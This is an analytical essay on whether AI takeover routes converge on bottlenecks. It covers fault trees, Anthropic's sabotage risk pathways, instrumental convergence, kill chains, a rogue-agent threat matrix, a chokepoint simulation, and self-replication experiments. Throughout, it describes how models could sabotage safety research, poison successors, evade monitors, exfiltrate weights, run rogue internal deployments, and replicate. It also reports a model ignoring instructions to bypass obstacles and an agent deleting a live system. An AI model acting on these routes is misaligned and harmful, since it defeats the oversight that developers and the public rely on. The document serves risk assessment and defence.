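Barrett and Baum drew a fault tree that makes the "ands" and "ors" explicit. Its top event is a major global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. An AND gate under the top event requires the superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage and then to act unsafely.

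Each input needs three of the six conditions. The AI gains an advantage only if an AI can improve itself to superintelligence, people build a "seed AI" that can start the process, and containment fails. It acts unsafely only if human attempts to make its goals safe fail, it doesn't make them safe itself, and nothing deters it. Only the first three conditions are bottlenecks for a decisive advantage.

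The alternatives come lower in the tree. A seed AI might have a new design or might emulate a whole human brain, and new designs branch further into different kinds. Brain emulation is itself a conjunction, since it requires scanning a brain, turning the scan into a digital model and simulating it. Barrett and Baum suggest that boards that review risky research could be more effective against some designs than others. For example, a board might easily notice a large project to build an AI partly modelled on the brain, but miss an AI that emerged from computer networks already in use. One safeguard may therefore not cover every route to the single box "Seed AI is created".

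Containment includes limits on how far the AI can improve itself and restrictions on what it can do afterwards. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either safeguard fails (an OR gate), but then write that the AI gains a decisive advantage if it becomes superintelligent and nobody contains the result (an AND gate). If each safeguard independently had a 30% chance of failing, containment would fail 51% of the time with the OR gate and 9% with the AND gate. The AND gate fits their definition of containment better, because an AI that improved itself but remained confined would not have gained a decisive advantage.

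They couldn't tell whether safe goals would require one safety measure or several, so they labelled two gates "AND/OR?" and suggested that analysts try both versions. They assigned no probabilities because they thought that estimating them rigorously would require much more research.

The shared conditions in this tree depend partly on what Barrett and Baum chose to model. They cover only AIs that improve themselves to superintelligence, so every route includes a seed AI. Their tree excludes Sotala's gradual transfer of power, which could happen through many ordinary AI systems that never redesign themselves. Adding it would remove "seed AI is created" as a bottleneck for takeover. Containment would remain a bottleneck only if it were defined broadly enough to include a society's refusal to hand over power.

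### Anthropic's lists of pathways

Sotala, Soares, and Barrett and Baum wrote about AIs that did not exist, but developers now list pathways for particular models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 for "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic then published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a report on Mythos Preview in April. The three reports list nine, eight and six pathways, respectively.

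| Pathway | October 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly in many small ways | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaking the developer's secrets | Yes | No | No |
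| Self-exfiltration and independent operation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting rogue deployment inside the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Skewing the decisions of major governments | Yes | Yes | No |

Anthropic (2025) describes these as intermediate outcomes that create the conditions for a later catastrophe, and none of them is a complete route to takeover. It expects the overwhelming majority of the risk it is studying to pass through at least one of them, or through something similar that the same safeguards would address. This makes the list as a whole a bottleneck, but a defender still has to guard every item because the risk could pass through any of them.

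Some pathways on the list are better understood as possible steps in one route than as separate alternatives. A model that hides a weakness in Anthropic's code makes other pathways easier for its successors, and a rogue deployment could go on to sabotage research or copy the model's weights.

The leak pathway disappeared first. In the pilot report, Anthropic said its evidence was least able to rule out this pathway, but that it was also the furthest removed from catastrophe. Leaks would increase catastrophic risk mainly by weakening Anthropic, and only on the company's assumption that its work reduces risk overall. This distance may be why the February list omits leaks. The omission isn't a sign that Anthropic had found a way to prevent them.

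Anthropic says it omitted the two pathways in April because it had released Mythos Preview only to a small set of outside customers. It judged that this limited release reduced the risk from outside use so much that the report did not need to consider it. Selling the model widely would reopen both pathways, even if the model itself did not change.

Although the list was shorter, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", because the model was more capable. Its next report, published in August 2026 and covering February to July, lists eight pathways that fall into pairs. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

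### One argument for many pathways

Anthropic's case for safety rests largely on claims that apply to every pathway. The pilot report claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide what it was doing during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across interactions. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic made four claims: models trained in the company's usual way were unlikely to have such goals, tests had found none, the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests, and it was too limited to carry out ambitious plans with the company's safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covered the whole company, used the same structure for sabotage, the first of its threat models.

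For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reasoned that a model causes harm through any of the six pathways only if it attempts the harmful action and the attempt succeeds. Both conditions are bottlenecks for all six pathways. Anthropic therefore assessed alignment, which affects whether the model would try, separately from monitoring and security, which affect whether it would succeed.

Anthropic then rated how much each safeguard or other mitigating factor helps against each pathway. One factor, that the model probably lacks the propensity to do such a thing, appears under every pathway in all three reports. In the pilot, Anthropic rated this factor strong for three of nine pathways and moderate for the other six. For Opus 4.6, it rated the factor strong for three of eight and moderate for the other five. For Mythos Preview, it rated the factor moderate for five of six and weak for the other.

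The weak rating was for rogue internal deployment. Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview ignore instructions to get past technical obstacles, and thought it somewhat plausible that the model would start an unauthorised copy to get around a limit on its permissions. A model could do this without any hidden long-term goal, so evidence that it has no such goal is less reassuring here. Anthropic was more confident that the model would not use the copy to do further harm.

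General claims also cover some pathways better than others, depending on what each pathway demands. In the pilot report, Anthropic reasoned that a model that makes mistakes on complex tasks would probably fail at a pathway with very complex steps, and that a pathway requiring many misaligned acts would probably reveal a consistent bad goal. Leaking secrets was the only one of the nine pathways that Anthropic rated low on both the complexity of the steps and the number of misaligned acts. For such a pathway, evidence about the model's general abilities and goals is not enough, and the developer needs defences designed for that pathway.

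Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine pathways all depend on a model having dangerous hidden goals. There is a 2% chance that it has them, and if it does, each pathway independently has a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1.92%. Closing one pathway lowers this only to 1.88%, while halving the chance of hidden goals lowers it to 0.96%. Anthropic's emphasis on shared claims makes sense if its pathways are connected in this way, like the earlier routes that depend on a shared stage. But if the model does have hidden goals, that one mistake weakens the case against all nine pathways.

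METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed both the pilot report and the Opus 4.6 report. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is also evidence about the whole list, but it would reveal little about a model that was waiting for a better opportunity.

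### What a long list can show

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* proposes that people can map the future with exhaustive taxonomies even though they cannot know it. Anthropic does not claim that its list is complete, and it writes in all three reports that nobody deeply understands the space of possible pathways. In the February and April reports, it claims that the listed pathways, together with others that involve similar risks and respond to similar safeguards, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. This is a reasonable way to deal with an incomplete list, but it doesn't help with a pathway that the shared safeguards would miss.

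Some taxonomies sort outcomes, so they don't show whether different routes share steps. For Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stix and colleagues placed 12 loss-of-control scenarios on scales of severity and persistence. This helps a government decide which outcomes deserve the most preparation. But completely different events can lead to equally severe and lasting harm, and scenarios that begin with the same breach can end very differently. To find a bottleneck, someone would have to break each of the 12 scenarios into steps and compare them.

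The main objection to all of these lists is that a list can have many entries without having many independent routes. In one part of their tree, for example, Barrett and Baum take three approaches to making an AI's goals safe, apply the same five types of failure to each, and divide every failure by whether it happens before or during the AI's self-improvement, which gives 30 entries at the bottom of the tree. They connect all 30 to one intervention, encouraging research on AI safety, although they note that it may work better against some than others.

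Sotala could reply that his routes don't need to be independent, because his answer to the critics requires only that another scenario could happen when the first does not. Adding a possible route can never lower the total chance of disaster, but it raises it only if the new route could work in some case where the old ones would fail. Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated and thinks their common cause, human incompetence, is the reason for pessimism. Anthropic goes further and relies on the connections between pathways, because they let one body of evidence count against many pathways.

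None of these replies shows that an AI could change routes when someone blocks one. The best case for that in Sotala's lists is a pair of routes that share no means. In one, an AI escapes and then redesigns itself to become far more intelligent. In the other, it stays confined while people follow its advice and gradually hand over power. A defence against escape would not stop the second route. But that route takes years and depends on people's trust, and an AI that had just been caught trying to escape would have lost much of that trust.

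## Taxonomies and models in which routes converge

An AI that escapes from its developer and an AI that stays and gives advice would work by different means, but both could use more money, computing power and influence. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that such resources help with many different aims and is the usual explanation of why a misaligned AI might seek power. A resource that AIs are likely to want is a bottleneck only if they cannot do without it, so instrumental convergence does not imply that AIs with different aims would have to gain power in the same way.

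### What most agents would want

Bostrom argues that because certain things would help with many goals, many agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that this does not follow. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for takeover needs the still stronger claim that agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a form of instrumental convergence, concedes that knowing a motive's direction but not its strength "yields an incentive, not a prediction".

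Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the normal case. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They illustrate it with an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down for good. Only the rooms offer further choices. Whenever an assignment of rewards makes shutdown the best option, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state in the right-hand room where the agent can remain makes going right the best option. At least as many assignments therefore favour going right as favour shutting down.

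Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same theorem, most assignments of rewards would then favour going there. So either designers could make AI safe by adding many such states, or the number of available states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would do.

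*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the thesis. Tarsney models ignorance about an agent's goals by treating them as randomly generated, and concludes that, in this sense, power helps with most goals. But he proves that we often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they offer unless we know something about its goals. For example, whether a fortune or a government post gives an AI more power may depend on what it wants to do. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

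Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about what AIs would seek. If two routes both lead to near-absolute power, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to take one of them, but the thesis gives no reason to expect different AIs to choose the same one. Thorstad's criticism does not settle the dispute about routes either, because it concerns how likely an AI is to attempt a takeover rather than what it would need to succeed.

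Even if most misaligned AIs would try to rent servers, this would not show that any of them needed to. Agents can also gain power that none of them sought, as in Sotala's scenario where people gradually transfer power to AI.

Continued operation comes closest to being both wanted and necessary. Tarsney borrows Stuart Russell's example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. But a model that had trained a successor to share its aim could let its developer retire it and still have that aim achieved. Such a route requires only that some system with that aim keeps running, which is harder for a defender to prevent than the survival of one model.

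### Kill chains

The kill chain, a method used by computer-security analysts, starts from what an attacker must do rather than what it wants. It describes an attack as a sequence of steps that must all be completed, so a failure at any step interrupts the attack. The US military used the idea to plan its own attacks, from finding a target to assessing the effects. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) applied it to intrusions into computer networks.

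Hutchins and colleagues divide a cyberattack into a chain of seven phases. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), builds a malicious file (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery) and makes its code run (exploitation). The attacker then sets up lasting access (installation), opens a channel for sending orders (command and control) and pursues its goal, such as stealing data (actions on objectives). They conclude that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary", because the attacker has to complete every phase.

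The paper's example shows how much this depends on how a phase is described. In a series of attempts over seven months, the defenders block delivery in December and discover a previously unknown exploit. In March the attacker reuses that exploit but changes how it builds and delivers the file, which gets past the earlier defences in those two phases. The attack still fails because the defenders have at least one working mitigation each time. Every attempt includes delivery, but an email attachment, a website and a USB stick are interchangeable ways to achieve it, so blocking one email stops only that attempt.

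Hutchins and colleagues also make an argument that applies even if every phase can be carried out in several ways. Attackers reuse tools because new ones take money and effort to develop, so defenders learn something from each failed attempt that may help them stop the next. If the defenders learn faster than the attacker adapts, switching methods takes the attacker a lot of money and effort. This is a good reason to doubt that routes are freely interchangeable, but it is weaker for an AI that could write new tools with little money or effort, because it would have less reason to reuse old ones.

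The chain also depends on where the attacker starts. Hutchins and colleagues describe an outsider who has to get a file across a trusted boundary. An AI agent that a company has deployed on its own network is already inside that boundary, so it may need no delivery phase, and a defence designed to keep intruders out would miss it.

### A threat matrix for rogue agents

*A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* starts from inside the boundary. Its author, who has a background in cybersecurity, treats a rogue AI agent as an intelligent insider and adapts MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of how attackers behave. The matrix has six stages:

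1. **Discovery:** the agent learns about itself, its surroundings and the people or systems that monitor it.
2. **Defence evasion:** it tries to get past logs, safety filters and human oversight.
3. **Resource acquisition:** it obtains money, computing power or human help.
4. **Exfiltration:** it copies its weights or valuable data to outside machines.
5. **Replication:** it gets copies of itself running on new machines.
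6. **Persistence:** it keeps operating when people try to shut it down.

The author allows the stages to overlap and does not claim that the matrix is exhaustive. Some entries under persistence are the author's own proposals, which no evidence yet supports.

The chain's stages follow largely from its endpoint, which weakens the support that a single chain covering every rogue agent would otherwise give the bottleneck view. The chain is meant to describe how an agent could achieve complete self-replication on computers that nobody monitors, so replication has to be one of the stages. Exfiltration is also a prerequisite if the developer keeps the weights secret, but an agent built on a model with public weights could skip it.

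Self-replication is not enough for a takeover and may not be necessary. An escaped model that occupied an economic niche, as Leike thought one might, could complete all six stages without coming close to decisive power. A model that stays with its developer until nobody can overrule it might never complete the fourth or fifth stage.

A different endpoint changes the chain. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) looked for public traces of AI systems outside human control and interviewed 14 experts. They needed two threat models. In the first, an agent escapes and acquires resources, much like the agent in the matrix. In the second, an agent that an institution has legitimately deployed goes beyond what its operators intended. People check its work less carefully as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give away. This agent does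 not have to escape, copy itself or find its own money.

Bollinger and colleagues think AI systems already have every ability the second threat requires. They cite a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon Web Services coding agent, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The incident shows that an agent can do damage from inside an institution, although one outage is far from lasting control.

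Bollinger and colleagues also propose a chokepoint that rests on a fact about the AI industry rather than on a choice of endpoint. The most capable AI systems do more and more of their reasoning while they run, and only a few cloud providers can host them. They consider traffic to these providers the most reliable place to detect a rogue agent, but acknowledge that agents running entirely on local machines leave fewer traces for outsiders. An agent inside an institution would also send traffic to the same providers for ordinary work, which may be why they suggest looking for that kind of agent in budgets, procurement records and regulatory filings.

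### Luuk's three ingredients

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Luuk offers the most explicit model in which routes converge. He works in research at Pfizer and at the University of Tartu, and he wants to explain why a superintelligent AI might not be able to take power quickly. He divides an agent's competence into three ingredients:

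- Intelligence (I) is how efficiently an agent picks out hypotheses that turn out to be right, compared with another agent that has the same knowledge and computing budget.
- Knowledge (K) is the set of relevant facts it can use without running new experiments or gaining new permissions.
- Control (C) is the set of actions it can carry out with its current permissions, tools and physical access.

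Luuk scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1 and writes competence as IKC + KC + C. The first term covers new discoveries, which require all three. The second covers known procedures, which an agent can follow without much intelligence. The third covers the effects of control alone. Luuk's example is a leader of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm without understanding economics or public health. To show that intelligence needs knowledge, Luuk argues that Archimedes did not discover relativity because he lacked two thousand years of mathematics and observations.

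Control appears in all three terms, so the formula equals C × (1 + K + IK). An agent with no control scores 0 however intelligent it is, while an agent with full control and nothing else scores 1 out of a possible 3. Luuk does not offer the formula as a precise law, but it makes control a bottleneck before he runs any simulation. This follows almost directly from his definition of control, because an agent that cannot act, even by sending a message, cannot affect anything. Nobody can withhold all control from an AI and still use it, so defenders have to decide which actions to withhold.

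### The chain from T1 to T6

Luuk then sets out conditions for a fast catastrophe. He defines "fast" as within minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" as over months or years.

| Condition | What it covers | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | A superintelligent agent exists | |
| T2 | Its knowledge at the start | T2a: enough; T2b: not enough |
| T3 | How it gets any missing knowledge | T3a: quickly; T3b: slowly |
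| T4 | How it turns knowledge into catastrophic control | T4a: quickly; T4b: slowly |
| T5 | Enough knowledge and control make it competent to cause a catastrophe | |
| T6 | Whether it misuses that competence | T6a: quickly; T6b: eventually; T6c: never |

The full condition is T1 and (T2a or (T2b and T3a)) and T4a and T5 and T6a. The agent may start with enough knowledge or acquire it quickly, but either way it must gain control quickly.

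Luuk matches the chain to three prototypical routes. In "disaster waiting to happen", something capable of causing a catastrophe already exists, and the agent only has to get past a narrow authorisation barrier. In digital-first escalation, the agent needs only digital power, so it can learn and gain control at computer speed. In physical-domain innovation, the agent has to invent something like a new material or pathogen, which requires slow experiments, so T3a fails and the fast route is unavailable.

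T1, T4a and T6a appear on both branches, but that does not make them bottlenecks for every takeover. Luuk writes in an appendix that the chain is sufficient but not necessary for a fast catastrophe, and that catastrophes could also happen slowly or by accident. T1 is not necessary on his own account of competence, since an agent with enough control can do great harm without being superintelligent. A company's slow handover of power to its AI would also fall outside the chain. Luuk shows that the routes he models share quick control as a step, but not that every takeover requires it.

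### How much faster intelligence makes an agent

Luuk also calculates how much time an agent can save by being more intelligent. He represents intelligence by a number β between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is β + (1 − β)r. The speed-up of one agent over another is the ratio of their chances.

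Luuk calls an agent with β = 0.9 superintelligent and one with β = 0.1 "regular". If half of the hypotheses are productive, the superintelligent agent is about 1.7 times as fast as the regular one. If one in 20 is productive, it is about 6.2 times as fast. The ratio never exceeds 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however rare productive hypotheses become.

The ceiling depends on values of β that Luuk chose rather than measured. His "random" agent has a β of 0.0009, which raises the ceiling to 1,000. The formula also assumes that both agents take equally long to test a hypothesis. Luuk calls this assumption the model's strongest structural commitment. He accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster, which his simulation does not capture. A superintelligent AI might gain more from inventing a faster test than from better choosing which slow tests to run.

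### What happened in the simulation

In Luuk's simulation, an agent explores 100 dimensions, each representing a hypothesis about the world. It tests one hypothesis at a time. If the result raises its "fitness", a score for what it has achieved, it keeps the gain and may be able to test hypotheses that depend on the one it just tested. Many scenarios contain hypotheses that only waste its time.

Luuk ran six scenarios. In the first two, the agent starts with 70% of the knowledge, and in the other four it starts with 10%. A test takes 1 unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one. Two scenarios have chokepoints, which stand for mandatory approvals. Luuk put them on the ten hypotheses that the most other hypotheses depend on, and made testing each one take 20 times as long in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. He ran each scenario 100 times at each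 of five levels of intelligence, for 3,000 runs in all, and measured the average time an agent took to complete every gain it could discover.

| Scenario | Random agent's time | Regular agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Superintelligent agent's advantage over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 22.8 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.9× |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 300 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 22.8× |
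| Digital | 814 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 77.2× |
| Digital with chokepoints | 927 | 146 | 51.5 | 18.0× |
| Physical | 80,626 | 8,753 | 979 | 82.4× |
| Physical with chokepoints | 79,062 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 42.8× |

Luuk concludes that chokepoints disproportionately slow down superintelligent agents. They cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the random agent from 77.2 times to 18.0 times in the digital case, and from 82.4 times to 42.8 times in the physical case. This is because an efficient agent wastes little time elsewhere, so waiting for approval takes up more of its total time.

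However, adding the same delay to two agents' completion times always shrinks the ratio between them. If one person finishes a job in 10 minutes and another takes 800, the first is 80 times as fast. If both have to wait an extra 40 minutes, the first is only about 17 times as fast. In Luuk's digital scenarios, chokepoints added about 41 units to the superintelligent agent's time and about 113 to the random agent's. The superintelligent agent's time grew by a larger proportion, but it still finished sooner than a regular agent that faced no chokepoints.

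The ratio is also a poor measure of danger because it depends on how slow the random agent is. Between the first two scenarios, Luuk changed only the number of useless hypotheses. The superintelligent agent's advantage over the random one rose from 1.9 times to 22.8 times because the random agent wasted more time, while the superintelligent agent's own time barely changed. Against arguments for fast takeoff, Luuk makes the related point that a large advantage over other agents need not mean rapid progress. By the same reasoning, people may not have time to respond even if the advantage is smaller.

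### Whether an agent could go round a chokepoint

Luuk's appendices show that agents in the simulation could not avoid the chokepoints, so their ending up there is not evidence for convergence. An agent can obtain a gain behind a chokepoint only by running the slow test. It also cannot test a hypothesis until it has confirmed all of the prerequisites, so no other line of research can replace a gated one. The superintelligent agent can, and usually does, postpone the slow tests, but Luuk describes their delays as ones "that no amount of intelligence can bypass".

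An agent finishes only when it has completed every gain it can discover, so it can't stop early to avoid the gains behind chokepoints. It can ignore a chokepoint only if there is no gain behind it, which the timings suggest is common. Each digital chokepoint adds 19 units to a test, so a delay of 41 units corresponds to about two chokepoints. In the physical case, each adds 400 units, so the superintelligent agent's extra 867 units also correspond to about two. On average, only about two of the ten chokepoints seem to have delayed the superintelligent agent.

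Luuk therefore assumes, rather than tests, that routes converge at the chokepoints. His simulation estimates how much delay unavoidable approvals would cause, not whether real approvals are unavoidable. Repeating it with other random seeds made no qualitative difference, which shows that the results are not flukes but does not test this assumption.

An AI might be able to take over without making every possible gain. Suppose any eight of ten capabilities would give it decisive power, and two of the ten were behind chokepoints. If the other eight did not depend on those two, the AI could acquire them without waiting for any approval. Luuk acknowledges that an intelligent agent's advantage would look larger at an earlier endpoint, because it makes productive gains first. He also found that the superintelligent agent works through the hypotheses that are easy to test before it reaches the gated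 ones, so at an earlier endpoint the chokepoints might not have slowed it at all.

One test for convergence would be to give each capability several alternative sets of prerequisites and stop the run once the agent has enough capabilities to take over. The result would support the bottleneck view if capable agents still spent most of their time held up at the same few points, and the interchangeable-routes view if that delay almost disappeared.

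Luuk's simulation also leaves out some of the protection that real approvals give. Its chokepoints only delay an agent, whereas a person who reviews a request can refuse it, ask questions or raise the alarm. Each delay is a multiple of the test time, so a digital agent that tests a hypothesis in one second waits only 20 seconds at a chokepoint, and a manager would probably take longer. Real approvals could therefore be much stronger than the simulated ones, provided the AI cannot avoid them.

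### Digital routes and exploitable flaws

Luuk accepts that his argument about slow experiments is weakest for purely digital routes. An agent that searches for software weaknesses can test many ideas quickly and in parallel, so it may soon gain the missing knowledge. He thinks this makes control more important, because an agent can escalate quickly only if it can also reach decisive control by digital means. He proposes putting "physics in the loop" by requiring physical keys or the approval of several people for the most important actions.

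He also accepts that his safeguards cannot stop an agent that gets past them and acts before anyone responds. He says this could happen, for example, where financial transfers run at machine speed or where anyone with the right credentials can change cloud systems.

A critic could go further and claim that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligent agent will find it. Luuk concedes that if this were true, controlling what an AI can do would ultimately be futile, leaving only alignment. But he replies that the claim does not follow from superintelligence, because the agent has to find the flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before the defenders do. Whether it can succeed depends on the particular system.

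Luuk is right that reasoning about intelligence alone can't settle this. But his reply also applies to his own chokepoints, because whether they hold depends on the particular system. An AI also may not need a flaw in every system. Suppose 20 organisations each control something that would give an AI decisive power, and each independently has a 10% chance of a flaw that the AI could find and use in time. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is about 88%. Requiring a physical key at all 20 would help more than fixing the software at any one of them, provided the key can't be attacked digitally. But Luuk expects resistance to such requirements, because companies have a commercial incentive to remove approvals that slow them down.

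## Whether an AI must copy itself out of its developer's systems

An AI developer has more control over its own network than over any other place where its models might act. If every takeover required a model to copy its weights out of that network, this self-exfiltration would be a chokepoint, and defenders could concentrate on a few data centres and their links to the outside world. Whether it is a chokepoint depends on how much a model could do while its weights stay on the developer's network.

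### What an escape involves

To escape, a model first has to obtain its own weights. These are usually stored on a different machine from the agent's harness, so the model would have to get past the security around them or be assigned work, such as AI development, that already gives it access.

It then has to move the weights, which may be the easiest stage to notice because the files are so large. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* suggests limiting how much data can leave a data centre. Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the developer lets 10 gigabytes a day leave the machines that store them. Copying out all the weights would take 100 days, even if the AI used the whole allowance and nobody became suspicious.

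The copy also has to run on outside machines, which someone has to pay for unless the AI hijacks them. Finally, it has to keep running. Owners notice slow machines, cloud companies close accounts and investigators trace traffic, so a copy that starts successfully may be shut down within a week.

Open-weight models, such as those in Alibaba's Qwen series, do not need to escape because their weights are already public. Escape can therefore be a bottleneck only for models whose developers keep the weights secret, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models.

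The argument that escape is the decisive step starts from Leike's rule of thumb that once a copy runs on someone else's computer, its developer can no longer monitor it or switch it off. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI safety group Palisade Research. He warns that we are rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world.

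Redwood Research argues that an AI planning something drastic would have good reason to escape monitoring first. Unless it is far more capable than people, it would need a great many actions to gain enough power for a catastrophe, and monitoring could catch it at any of them. Starting an unmonitored copy of itself may take very few actions. Redwood Research proposes that a developer's safety case, its structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, should show both that the AI can't cause a catastrophe while the safeguards apply and that it can't start running without them.

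This is a good argument for guarding the moment when a model escapes monitoring. It supports guarding the edge of the network only if a model has to leave the network to escape monitoring.

### What replication tests have joined together

In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published RepliBench, an early attempt to measure these stages. It tested the parts of replication separately, in a closed environment and, where possible, with simulated payment processors and cloud providers. In one group of tasks, an agent had to set up copies of itself across a network, and testers checked whether a copy could do the same job. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* (2026) reports that models then could start cloud servers but struggled with providers' identity checks and with keeping an installation stable.

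Testing the parts of a task separately is most informative when a model fails, because a model that can't do a necessary part can't do the whole task. A model that can do every part may still fail to combine them.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Palisade Research study in which an agent had to find a weakness in another machine, break in, take the credentials it needed, transfer a model's weights and harness, and start a working copy.

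| Model acting as the agent | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |

Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* explains that the researchers asked the GPT and Claude models to install Qwen instead of copying themselves, because the GPT and Claude files are not publicly available. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it could break into a machine and set up a model there, and is not evidence that it could have obtained its own weights.

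Each new copy could attack another machine. After a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it after three hops, while the last copy was still working. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports the researchers' view that shutting down such an agent across borders would be a "jurisdictional nightmare".

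An agent that fails on one machine can try another, so even a modest success rate can be enough. With a 33% chance of success on each machine, an agent that made four independent attempts would succeed at least once about 80% of the time.

Real machines may be much harder targets. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted by Futurism, compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly". The researchers had planted the weaknesses deliberately, and he thinks the results might look far less alarming in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. He adds that an agent would attract a lot of attention if it sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network every time it hacked a new machine. That objection is strongest for the largest models, which are also the most likely to be capable of a takeover.

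In October 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether models small enough to avoid this problem could spread through household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes, which often have poor security. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026), small models, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests that left out some of the security steps. Anthropic warned that small models could replicate without help by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

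In the same research, Anthropic ran one model across 15 cheap Android TV devices that it had connected for the purpose. Playtech notes that the model ran slowly, but that the experiment showed computing power need not come from expensive servers. A slow model on household devices could be a serious nuisance and very hard to remove. But it would be much weaker than the models developers still controlled, so it would probably fall behind, as Leike expected of an escaped model.

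None of these tests combined all four stages. Air and colleagues tested moving the weights and running them elsewhere together. Their copies stayed up for a short time, but the weights were public and nobody was trying to remove the copies. Anthropic showed separately that a model could run on household hardware and that agents could spread under simplified conditions. No one has yet tested the hardest case, in which a model takes its own guarded weights out of a developer's network and keeps a copy running on the open internet while people hunt for it.

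### Running unauthorised inside the developer

The main counterexample to the bottleneck claim is an AI that never leaves its developer's systems. Redwood Research calls any use of a model without its safeguards a rogue deployment. This can happen outside the developer's systems, after the weights have left, or inside them. For example, an agent doing AI development might run an unmonitored copy of itself on computing power that its developer had set aside for an experiment. It would not have to move weights out of those systems or find new machines.

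Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says in Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së* that unauthorised copying may be more likely in a place people have already built to run powerful models.

Human attackers could also misuse a model without copying it out of its developer's systems. Redwood Research describes hackers who break into an AI company but can't get the weights out. They could run the model in the company's own data centre and use it remotely, which would give them most of the benefits of stealing it. A limit on outgoing data would then protect the weights from theft without preventing their misuse.

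An internal rogue deployment might be much harder to prevent than exfiltration, because no large file has to leave the developer's network. It is easier to end, though, because the developer knows where its data centre is and can shut the whole place down, at great expense. An AI that has copied itself out could survive even if people decided to shut it down, but one that stays inside has to keep them from making that decision, which it could do by staying hidden or by making itself too useful to lose.

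A small internal deployment could also be a first step to a larger one. Redwood Research suggests that even one hour on ten processors might let an AI take thousands of unmonitored actions, which it could use to look for a way to stay longer. A developer that checked only for large, lasting misuse of its computers would miss this first step.

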